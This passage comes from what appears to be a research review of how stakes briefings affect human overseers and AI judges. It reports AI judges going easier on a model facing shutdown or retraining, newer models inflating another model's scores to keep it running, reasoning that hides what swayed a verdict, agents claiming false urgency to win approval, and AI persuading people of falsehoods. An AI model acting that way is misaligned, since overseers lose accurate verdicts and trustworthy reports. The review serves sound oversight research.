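| Does not say this | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

Frightening messages worked better when they assured people that they could do something effective, but they also worked without this assurance, which contradicts the strong prediction that fear without a remedy backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average. In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24).

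Results varied widely between experiments, which the averages don't show. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella, a stronger threat had no effect (−0.01) when the message offered little assurance but a large effect (0.81) when it offered more. In another, by France and colleagues, the threat worked slightly better without the assurance. Fear appeals could therefore backfire for some people even though they don't on average.

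How likely the danger seems may matter as much as how severe it is. Messages that stressed only severity had no reliable effect on behaviour (interval −0.08 to 0.42), while those that also stressed people's own risk did (0.24 to 0.63). The intervals overlap, so the difference is uncertain. But it fits the hiring experiment described earlier, in which a warning that similar systems had made errors increased checking, while a reminder of responsibility did not clearly increase it. Many stakes briefings describe how bad a mistake would be but not how likely the overseer is to encounter a fault.

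These results measure whether a message persuades people, not whether they then judge accurately. An operator who was urged to refuse anything suspicious and then refused everything would count as a success in such a study. The results are more encouraging for a message that recommends a useful check, but overseers have to repeat that check hundreds of times, and fear appeals worked less well for repeated actions.

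Researchers still dispute how useful fear appeals are. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a debate that Kok and colleagues revived by arguing that fear appeals work only in rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

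### How much fear a written briefing causes

Tannenbaum and colleagues found direct measures of fear in only 71 of their 248 samples. In those, the messages raised fear by an average of one standard deviation. Some used pictures or videos, and many described dangers to the reader's own health. A line on a screen about harm to a company's clients will probably frighten people less.

Computer security warnings are a closer comparison. In *When information security depends on font size*, nearly 1,500 people were divided into five groups. One group saw no fear appeal, and the others saw warnings that varied in how threatening and prominent they were. The warnings had only a small effect on fear (f = 0.16), with average fear in the most and least frightened groups differing by about a third to half of a standard deviation. The most threatening and prominent warning also raised people's intention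 to protect themselves compared with the mildest one.

A single written briefing is unlikely to make most overseers anxious enough to hurt their performance, because it involves neither a prize worth a month's spending nor an audience. Even the more frightening messages in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis usually moved people in the recommended direction.

The risk is greater when the briefing comes with other pressures, such as a watching supervisor, a time limit or a job that depends on the result. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, a 30-second limit harmed decisions more than a financial penalty did. Some overseers are also more anxious to begin with, and we can learn little about them from an average rise in fear.

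Fear may be most useful after a near miss, which, unlike a general warning, gives people a particular mistake to learn from. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* describes an argument by Baumeister and colleagues that emotions often guide behaviour by making people reflect on what they have just done. A driver frightened while overtaking near a dangerous bend may learn not to overtake when approaching one. An operator who almost sends the raw invoice rows may learn to open every attachment before sending it outside the company.

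## Whether high stakes make overseers easier to persuade

Before deciding about the invoice file, the employee might read a message from the agent explaining why the auditor needs it. Research on persuasion suggests that a stakes briefing could either help or hurt the employee's judgment of that explanation. People who think an issue matters examine arguments more closely, so the briefing should help the employee notice a bad reason. But anxious people rely more on advice and are worse at judging it, so a briefing that frightens the employee could make the same bad reason more convincing.

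If the first prediction is right, the employee would be better at telling good reasons from bad, and so would accept more good ones and fewer bad ones. If the second is right, the employee would accept more of both.

### When the outcome affects the listener

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had 145 students at the University of Missouri listen to a recorded proposal that all students should have to pass an exam in their major before graduating. They told half the students that the change might come the following year, when it could affect them, and the other half that it might come in ten years.

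The recording gave either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. The strong ones used statistics, such as test scores that had stopped falling at universities with such an exam. The weak ones relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author who had taken the exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Students were also told that the proposal was based on a report either by a commission led by a Princeton professor or by a class at a local high school.

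The table shows how much students favoured the exam afterwards, in standard deviations. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

| Arguments | Source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Expert commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong | High-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak | Expert commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak | High-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Students who heard strong arguments favoured the exam more than those who heard weak ones, by about 1.1 standard deviations when it was planned for next year and could affect them, but only about 0.3 when it was ten years away. The expert commission's advantage as a source was larger for the distant exam (about 0.7) than for next year's (about 0.1).

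Having something at stake made strong arguments more effective with students and weak ones less effective. Average support was about the same at both levels of involvement, so having something at stake didn't make students harder to persuade in general.

Each combination had only about 18 students, and the finding that involvement reduced the influence of the source barely reached statistical significance. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, which used magazine advertisements featuring either sports celebrities or ordinary people. But *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, describes the results of such studies as "somewhat unstable".

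The students also had a personal reason to care, because they might have to take the exam. Most stakes briefings describe harm to other people, which may motivate an overseer less.

### Strong arguments can be false

Petty and Cacioppo called an argument strong if people had mostly favourable thoughts when told to think about it. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) repeats O'Keefe's objection that this definition protects the theory from failure. If careful listeners were not swayed by a "strong" argument, researchers could conclude that it had not been strong after all.

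The bigger problem for oversight is that an argument can be strong in this sense without being true. The students couldn't check the statistics about other universities. Similarly, an employee who carefully reads a false but plausible message from an agent may find it convincing, perhaps more so than one who skims it. Close reading exposes flaws in the reasoning, but finding a false statement usually requires checking information outside the message.

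Existing opinions could also limit the benefit. The dissertation proposes that involvement leads to even-handed scrutiny only when people have little organised knowledge of the topic, and its two experiments gave this some support. An operator who has approved hundreds of similar requests may already have firm views about them and put the extra effort into defending those views.

### Anxiety and the use of advice

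The main evidence for the second prediction is *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012), which reports eight experiments. In the first, according to the magazine Knowledge at Wharton, 102 students estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph. Anxious people were more likely than people in a neutral mood to seek advice and rely on it.

In the later experiments, anxiety lowered people's confidence in themselves, which explained why they turned to advice. Anxiety also made them process information less well, but that did not explain their greater reliance on advice. In three experiments, anxious people failed to tell good advice from bad, and in another they failed to tell advisers with a conflict of interest from those without one.

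That last result matters when the advice comes from an AI system under review or from a supplier hoping for payment. An anxious overseer might know that the adviser gains from approval and still not discount the advice.

Not all unpleasant emotions have this effect. Gino and Schweitzer (2008), in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, found that anger made people less receptive to advice and gratitude made them more receptive. Being more receptive made their judgements more accurate in those experiments. A briefing that angers overseers because they see it as a threat could therefore lead them to ignore good advice rather than accept bad advice.

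Both papers call for particular caution because Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies this. The 2012 paper has a page on Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators report where the data for their joint studies came from. Having a page there doesn't show that anything is wrong with the paper, but its findings need independent replication before employers base any policy on them.

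### Which prediction fits an overseer

Petty and colleagues say that people evaluate arguments carefully when they are both motivated and able to do so. Telling overseers the stakes can motivate them, but their ability depends partly on time. An overseer with 15 seconds per case can't work through a long justification and has to judge it by something simpler, such as its source or length. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an experiment in which people who appeared to be using such shortcuts agreed more with nine arguments than with three.

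The ability to check may affect overreliance under higher stakes, and it matters for the second prediction too. If anxiety makes people rely more on advice by lowering their self-confidence, it should do less harm to an employee who can open the file and see the raw invoice rows, because that employee doesn't have to depend on self-confidence.

The source of the fear may also matter. According to SmartCompany, the 2012 study used unrelated music, films or writing tasks to make people anxious, and left anxiety about the decision itself for later work. Checking a request can relieve an overseer's fear of approving a bad one, but not their worry about losing their job. Briefing overseers on the stakes may therefore be less dangerous than the anxiety experiments suggest when they can check the request, but not necessarily when they can't.

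A written briefing alone probably won't frighten most people much, so the first prediction seems more likely for an overseer who reads a short warning and has the time and evidence to check the case. The second seems more likely for someone who is already anxious, has to decide quickly and can't verify what the AI has written. These conditions are inferences from separate studies, since none of the experiments varied the stakes, the time and the ability to check together.

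### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had strong reasons to do well. In the experiments on political opinions, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters, who helped choose the policies, prepared for hours and could win £1,000.

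| Persuader | Average change in support, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |

Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

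Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

Among people the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading gives an overseer little protection, because an approved action may take effect within seconds.

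AI persuasion can be much weaker in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this chatbot had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

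The researchers conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the wider world. Overseers are less protected, because their job often requires them to read an AI system's case for its own action. They resemble the people in the open conversation more than those who used the secretly persuasive chatbot.

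Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues varied what was at stake for the people being persuaded, and none of those people were overseeing an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI could influence the people who audit it, but add that it may be more or less persuasive when more than a £1 donation is at stake. Their results show the persuasion overseers may face, but not whether telling overseers the stakes makes them more or less resistant to it.

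### Whether knowing the source helps

Overseers usually know they are reading an AI's argument, but this seems to give them little protection. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved views by almost 10 points. Labelling the messages as AI-generated or as written by a human expert did not change how persuasive they were, although most participants believed the labels.

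People may be easier to persuade in conversation when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model replied to every participant, but some thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw little point in arguing with an AI because they believed its position was fixed.

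Warning people about persuasion did not clearly make them harder to persuade either. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 9 points out of 100 when researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Without the warning, the reduction was about 11 points, and the difference could be due to chance. The AI had good evidence, so there was little reason for a warning to weaken its effect.

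However, AI can persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and people rated it as more informative when it promoted the theory. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information greatly weakened its promotion of conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

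Learning the right answers protected people better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI adviser.

| Adviser's record so far | Persuaded people, with feedback | Persuaded people, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

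People learned to distrust the bad adviser only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, the bad adviser was at least as persuasive as the good one. An operator who seldom learns how past approvals turned out is in the same position. People who enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion best. This is consistent with the first prediction, but it doesn't show that telling someone the stakes would make them harder to persuade.

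### When the AI under review describes the stakes

Claims about stakes can also come from someone who gains from a particular decision, such as a supplier waiting for payment. An agent can behave as if it had such an interest, for instance if its training rewarded it for finishing tasks.

Fraudulent messages often claim to be urgent or to come from someone in authority. In the exam study, the expert source swayed students much less when they had more at stake, which is a rough guide to the effect of authority. The closest evidence on urgency is that Haduong and Smith's 30-second limit made decisions worse. Neither experiment involved fraud, and a claim that time is short differs from an actual time limit, so deceptive messages could have larger or smaller effects.

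The rule for ideal thresholds shows how much could depend on believing such a claim. Suppose approving a bad request costs $90. Refusing a good one normally costs $10, but it costs $810 if the request is truly urgent, as 1% of requests are. A needless refusal then costs $18 on average, so the employee should refuse when the chance of a fault is above about 17%.

Now the agent writes that the request is urgent. If agents always write this when it is true and half the time when it is false, the claim doubles the odds of urgency, and the chance that the request is urgent rises from 1% to about 2%. The cut-off for refusing should therefore rise only to about 22%. An employee who takes the claim at face value will use a cut-off of 90% and approve almost anything.

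This calculation assumes that sound and faulty requests are equally likely to come with such a claim. If faulty requests come with one more often, the claim is also evidence of a fault and should make the employee more suspicious. In both cases, the employee should consider how often the agent would make the claim if it were false, rather than how alarming it sounds.

### After a briefing about catastrophe

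If an employer has described the work in terms of catastrophe, the overseer may find later claims of catastrophe more plausible. This is an inference, not an experimental result. The briefing comes from a trusted source and makes very serious consequences seem a normal part of the job, so the overseer may expect them more often.

In the example, suppose the briefing leads the employee to think that 10% of requests are truly urgent instead of 1%. The cut-off for refusing then rises from 17% to 50% before the agent writes anything, and the same weak claim of urgency raises it to about 63%. The employee could weigh the agent's claim correctly and still approve far too many requests, because the briefing made emergencies seem more common than they are.

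The effect of a claim about the stakes probably depends on whether it agrees with the employer's warning. If the employer has warned only about wrong approvals, the employee may distrust a claim that refusal would be disastrous, because it goes against the briefing. A claim that approval would be disastrous agrees with the briefing, so the employee may accept it too easily and refuse a good request. Accountability would strengthen these effects if the employee wanted to match the employer's view.

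The effect could be small for two reasons. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear gain from making messages more frightening, so a second alarming claim may add little to the first. Overseers who hear about catastrophe every day may also stop taking such claims seriously, including the few that are true.

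## What happens when an AI judge is told the stakes

A company could have an AI model check the invoice request in place of the employee, and put the line about serious harm in the model's instructions. Many organisations already use models as judges. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), these judges score answers for training other models, moderate content and arbitrate between agents. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies of their use in healthcare.

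Mentioning consequences in an AI judge's instructions can change its verdict, because the instructions are part of the text that determines the verdict. This can happen even though the judge has no wages or career at risk.

### Messages about the fate of the rated model

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, gave AI judges the same answers with different messages about the consequences of their scores. They collected 1,520 answers to questions from three standard tests. HarmBench and WildGuard are mainly attempts to get harmful material out of a model, while MT-Bench contains ordinary questions. Some answers were sound, some were borderline, some were plainly harmful, and some were refusals. A borderline answer might accurately describe what happens when bleach meets ammonia but leave out the safety advice.

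Three models rated each answer as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, for 18,240 judgments in all. One set said only that the judge was a helpful AI assistant. Another added that the rated model would be retrained if its scores were consistently low, a third that it would be permanently shut down if its scores were low, and the fourth that it would be deployed to millions of users if its scores were high.

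The messages had their clearest effect on borderline answers to HarmBench questions. The table shows how often each judge called them unsafe.

| Judge | No message | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The largest fall on the two safety tests, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came with the deployment message. Gupta and colleagues had expected that message to make judges stricter, since a harmful model would reach millions of people. They speculate that training on human preferences makes models avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important. A simpler explanation is that a low score is bad for the rated model in all three messages, because it leads to retraining, shutdown or a blocked deployment.

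The messages make a false alarm seem worse, so under the rule for ideal thresholds, a judge that took them into account should flag less. None of them mentions people whom a dangerous answer might hurt, so the experiment can't show what a judge does when told that a miss would harm someone. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes a study in which newer models inflated another model's scores to keep it running, so leniency towards a model facing shutdown may not be limited to these judges.

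### One judge's change in threshold

Sensitivity and threshold apply to AI judges as well as people, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas to calculate them for language models. The table gives both measures for Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on HarmBench, with and without the shutdown message.

| | No message | Shutdown message |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged, of 150 | 144 (96.0%) | 138 (92.0%) |
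| Sound answers flagged, of 150 | 15 (10.0%) | 11 (7.3%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 2.86 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.23 | +0.02 |

The judge flagged fewer answers of both kinds, mainly because its threshold for flagging rose. The fall in sensitivity is small enough to be chance. Accuracy on these 300 answers barely changed, from 93.0% to 92.3%, but misses doubled from 6 to 12. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 9, the total loss rises from 69 to 119.

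### How far to trust the leniency result

Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on the two safety tests show leniency, and that chance would almost never produce so many. But they count comparisons with no change as lenient. In their detailed results, unsafe verdicts fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16.

Most of the pattern comes from HarmBench, which had 30 falls and 3 rises. WildGuard was close to evenly split, with 16 falls and 13 rises. The next table averages the changes over the three judges and three messages.

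| Kind of answer | Change in unsafe verdicts, HarmBench | Change in unsafe verdicts, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | −2.0 points | +0.2 points |
| Borderline | −5.9 points | −1.3 points |
| Plainly harmful | −2.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Refusal | −0.6 points | 0.0 points |

On MT-Bench, which is not included in the count of 72, the judges called refusals unsafe more often with each of the messages. So the messages did not make the judges more lenient about everything.

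The significance test also treats the 72 comparisons as independent, but the judges rated the same answers each time, and each judge's verdicts without a message served as the baseline for all three messages. If a judge happened to be unusually strict in the baseline round, all three messages would seem to make it more lenient. This is a particular concern for DeepSeek-R1-32B, which rated each answer only once per message, at a setting that makes its output partly random. The detailed results also cover only about 3,460 of its 4,560 judgments with a message, although the paper says no judgment had to be excluded.

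The experiment also lacked a group that received a neutral extra sentence, so any added text might have had a similar effect. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take this possibility seriously in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They had four models classify patients' risk of diabetes as high or low. Adding that both kinds of error were equally costly pushed every model towards "low". That statement could matter to a model that would otherwise treat misses as worse, but the result shows that text about costs can shift verdicts even when it favours neither answer.

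None of the three judges that Gupta and colleagues tested was among the strongest models of 2026, and other judges may behave differently. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared AI judges' conclusions about pairs of systems with people's conclusions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with people on 22 of 23 pairs, while GPT-6 Luna agreed on only 7 of the 14 pairs for which it reached a conclusion.

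### What the written reasoning left out

DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning in 4,560 judgments and report finding no signs of the messages. They conclude that people can't detect the bias by reading the reasoning.

The search was for words and phrases such as "retrain", "shut down" and "millions of users", so it could miss a paraphrase. But the list also included "production" and "consequence", which should turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The lack of any matches suggests that the search did not work properly.

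*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that AI judges favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, but their explanations almost never mentioned the label. An employee who audits an AI judge by reading its explanations may therefore not learn what influenced its decisions.

### Messages about harm to users

Nobody seems to have directly repeated Gupta and colleagues' experiment on newer models. The closest study is *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which had eight models decide whether code samples contained a security flaw. The samples included 435 flawed pieces of code and a corrected version of each. One message warned that missing a flaw could lead to a security breach and serious damage to the system and its users. Another said that recognising safe code prevents delays from false alarms.

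The table shows hits and false alarms for the three commercial models.

| Model | No message | Harm to users | Delays from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 90% and 86% | 91% and 89% | 69% and 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% and 63% | 67% and 67% | 53% and 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% and 80% | 94% and 87% | 74% and 67% |

Averaged over all eight models, the warning about harm barely changed the hit rate (−0.2 points), while the message about delays cut it by 25 points and cut false alarms by about the same amount. Repeated runs typically varied by only about 3 points, so the effect of the message about delays is not noise.

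Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate missed flaws with breaches, so the warning adds little, whereas a reason to avoid false alarms is new to them. Some of the models also flagged about 90% of the flawed code without any message, so they had little room to flag more. Limited room can't be the whole explanation, because three models flagged about half or less and their rates changed by only −7, +3 and +8 points.

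The task was also extremely hard for these models. GPT 5.2's d′ was about 0.2 without a message, so it could barely tell flawed code from corrected code. The researchers limited explanations to ten words, which left little room for analysis. A warning might help a judge more if it can find the faults and has space to work through the evidence.

A model may flag flawed code without finding the flaw. When GPT 5.2 was told that a renowned security engineer had written the code, it flagged nine flawed pieces that it had passed when told nothing about the author and when told the author was a junior developer. It identified the real flaw in only two of the nine.

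Changing the task had a larger effect than the warning about harm. Instructing models to look for violations of secure-coding rules raised hits by 16 points on average, but in seven of the eight models, false alarms rose by more than hits.

### Stating the costs in numbers

A message could instead tell the judge how much worse one error is than the other, which the rule for ideal thresholds requires. Liu and colleagues told their models that missing a case of diabetes was up to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or the reverse. The worse a miss was relative to a false alarm, the further a model should have leaned towards "high" rather than "low".

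Researchers tested four models with three wordings of the same statement. Only 2 of the 12 combinations moved in the right direction on both sides. Those two combinations used the larger models with the original wording, and the same models failed when the researchers rephrased the statement. The models were older and answered without written reasoning, so newer ones may do better.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) shows how such decisions go wrong. The researchers asked six small models how likely an event was, such as a student dropping out. In a new session, they gave each model the same facts, told it how bad each kind of error would be, and asked for both a probability and a decision. The added information should change only the decision, not the probability.

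When the models answered directly, telling them the stakes changed the probabilities they gave by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just given. A stakes message can therefore change the probability a model assigns to a fault, as well as its decision threshold.

Writing out the calculation reduced the contradictions to 5% to 8% in the three models that did best. In another test, the researchers left out one or both costs in half of the cases. Models that answered directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, only 11% to 43% of the time. A judge told only one of the costs may therefore give a confident verdict without noting that the other is missing.

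### Reminders of duty and separate checks

Reminding an AI judge of its duty can change what it writes more than what it decides. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models wrote court rulings after a lawyer's argument that contained a planted error. When the judge's obligation was stated, 25% of rulings explicitly corrected the error, up from 9%, but the models adopted the error just as often. They adopted it in only 2.9% of rulings overall, so there was little room for improvement.

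Claims about the case itself have a stronger effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that telling AI judges a fault is present moves their verdicts far more than asking them to check for one. On four of five datasets, false claims of failure turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than false claims of success did, so AI judges don't always err towards leniency.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) shows why the direction of a claim can matter. Liu and Gao ran 16,572 code audits with eleven model configurations, often adding notes from an analysis tool. Some notes included a false claim that a safety check was present, and others included a false claim that one was missing.

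One DeepSeek model detected flawed code 64% of the time when given false assurances, compared with 75% when given true notes about the same operations. False alarms unexpectedly raised the share of corrected code that it correctly cleared, from 67% to 79%. In its answers, the model typically located the safety check at the place named in the alarm and rejected the alarm. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

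When asked in a separate request to verify each claim, the model refuted 76% of false assurances and a similar share of false alarms (79%). Instructions within the audit were less reliable. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% in one sample, but only from 38% to 45% in a new one, an increase that could be due to chance.

Moving verification into a separate step worked better, raising accuracy from 54% to 66% on new code in a test Liu and Gao had planned beforehand. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but that gain could be due to chance. They did not vary the stakes, but if a direct request to verify claims has such unreliable effects, a general warning about harm is unlikely to produce careful checking by itself.

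### What carries over to people

A message can shift the threshold of both people and AI judges without improving their sensitivity, but a particular message is much less likely to have the same effect on both. Kunar and colleagues' emotive passage led people to miss fewer cancers, while the warning about harm to users left AI judges' hit rate almost unchanged. People who learn how serious each kind of error is usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, whereas some of Liu and colleagues' models moved theirs in the wrong direction.

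Telling an employee the stakes may also work through different causes than telling an AI judge. The employee may open the attachment or become anxious, whereas a judge that has to give an immediate verdict on a fixed text can't gather more evidence. A briefing might therefore help the employee even if it fails with an AI judge, or only frighten the employee even if it works with the judge.

A small shift can also matter more in an AI judge than in a human one. People vary widely in how they respond to the same instruction, but a company may use one model with one set of instructions for every case. If that model's hit rate falls from 96% to 92%, as Qwen2.5-72B's did, it misses 40 more of every 1,000 harmful answers. The shift is easier to measure in a model, because the company can present the same cases again in a new session, where the model doesn't remember its earlier verdicts.

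## How to brief evaluators and operators

An operator who reads only an agent's approval prompt usually doesn't learn how harmful a mistake would be or how often the agent makes one. Anthropic gives some of this information in a long article about its product, which users may never read. In it, the company advises users to review "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure" themselves, and reports that its automated check let through 11% of the dangerous commands in its own test.

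Other overseers hear why someone has to check the AI's work but little about what to expect. In their grading workshops, Faas and colleagues told participants that university rules required a person to check the AI's marks for errors. Afterwards, they wanted a clearer idea of their responsibilities and of what the AI could do. The participants preferred to look for undeserved marks, using the AI's known weaknesses as a guide, rather than check every answer.

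### What EU law asks for

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to supply them in a way that enables overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article doesn't specify how to create that awareness or explicitly require anyone to tell overseers how serious a mistake would be.

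These rules don't apply yet because an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

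Companies that provide or use AI must already take measures to help their staff understand it, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce and argues that the focus on providers neglects two causes of automation bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. A provider might try to meet the requirement by stating in the manual that the system can be wrong, while the employer gives overseers 15 seconds per case.

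### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, University of Deusto, 2026) reports three experiments on whether such a sentence helps. Participants classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended an answer for the first 60 pictures, and participants judged the last 25 alone. The AI was wrong about ten of the 60, always on the same kind of picture, in which one colour had a narrow majority of 60% to 40%.

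The first experiment had 175 students, and the other two had 198 and 243 online participants. The general warning in the later experiments was that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make wrong recommendations. The unwarned groups read only that such systems can help reduce human error. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
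|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | About 30% | About 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | About 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy, but the difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant. They also describe experiments by Kim and Song, in which people accepted less of an AI's advice after reading either its accuracy rate or its error rate than after reading neither, and the wording made no difference. So an employer can't count on "20% wrong" working better than "80% correct".

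While the AI was on, the general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment but not in the third. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1 to 16). So the warning probably helps, but not nearly enough. In the third experiment, people with the AI and a warning still made eight times as many errors on these pictures as people without the AI.

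The warning may also stop people from picking up the AI's mistaken habits. In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never had it, while warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

None of the warnings noticeably increased errors on the pictures that the AI got right. This is some evidence that the warnings don't cause underreliance, though most of those pictures were easy enough to judge without advice.

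People can know that an AI makes mistakes and still fail to catch them. The students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong advice most often, yet they later gave the closest estimate of its error rate. They guessed 22%, while the other two groups guessed 27% and 35%, and the true figure was 17%. Nobody had told them that the AI failed on one kind of narrow majority. A warning about this would have shown them where to look, but Vicente and Matute didn't test one.

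### What to put in a briefing

A briefing can cover much more than the fact that AI makes mistakes. The table gives examples, with invented figures, for the employee with the invoice file.

| Content | Example | What the employee can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | "A wrong approval could seriously harm our clients." | Refuse more readily, or try harder |
| Costs of both errors | "A leak is about 9 times as bad as a needless refusal." | Refuse if the chance of a fault is above 10% |
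| How often and where the agent fails | "About 1 in 50 exports contains raw rows that the agent should have summarised." | Estimate the chance of a fault and know what to look for |
| How to check | "Open the attachment and look for individual invoices." | Find the fault |
| Who will review the decision | "An auditor will ask what you checked in a sample of approvals and refusals." | Prepare to explain the check |

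The threshold rule requires both the costs and the failure rate among the requests the employee sees. If an automated check has already removed most of the faulty ones, the agent's overall failure rate will overstate the danger.

Instructions on how to check are the most useful part of a briefing when an overseer could find the fault but wouldn't know where to start. They can't replace access to the evidence.

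Naming the reviewer adds accountability and the risks that come with it. Reviewing a sample of both approvals and refusals gives the employee less reason to favour whichever decision goes unreviewed. Asking what the employee checked adds process accountability, which suits cases where faults are rare.

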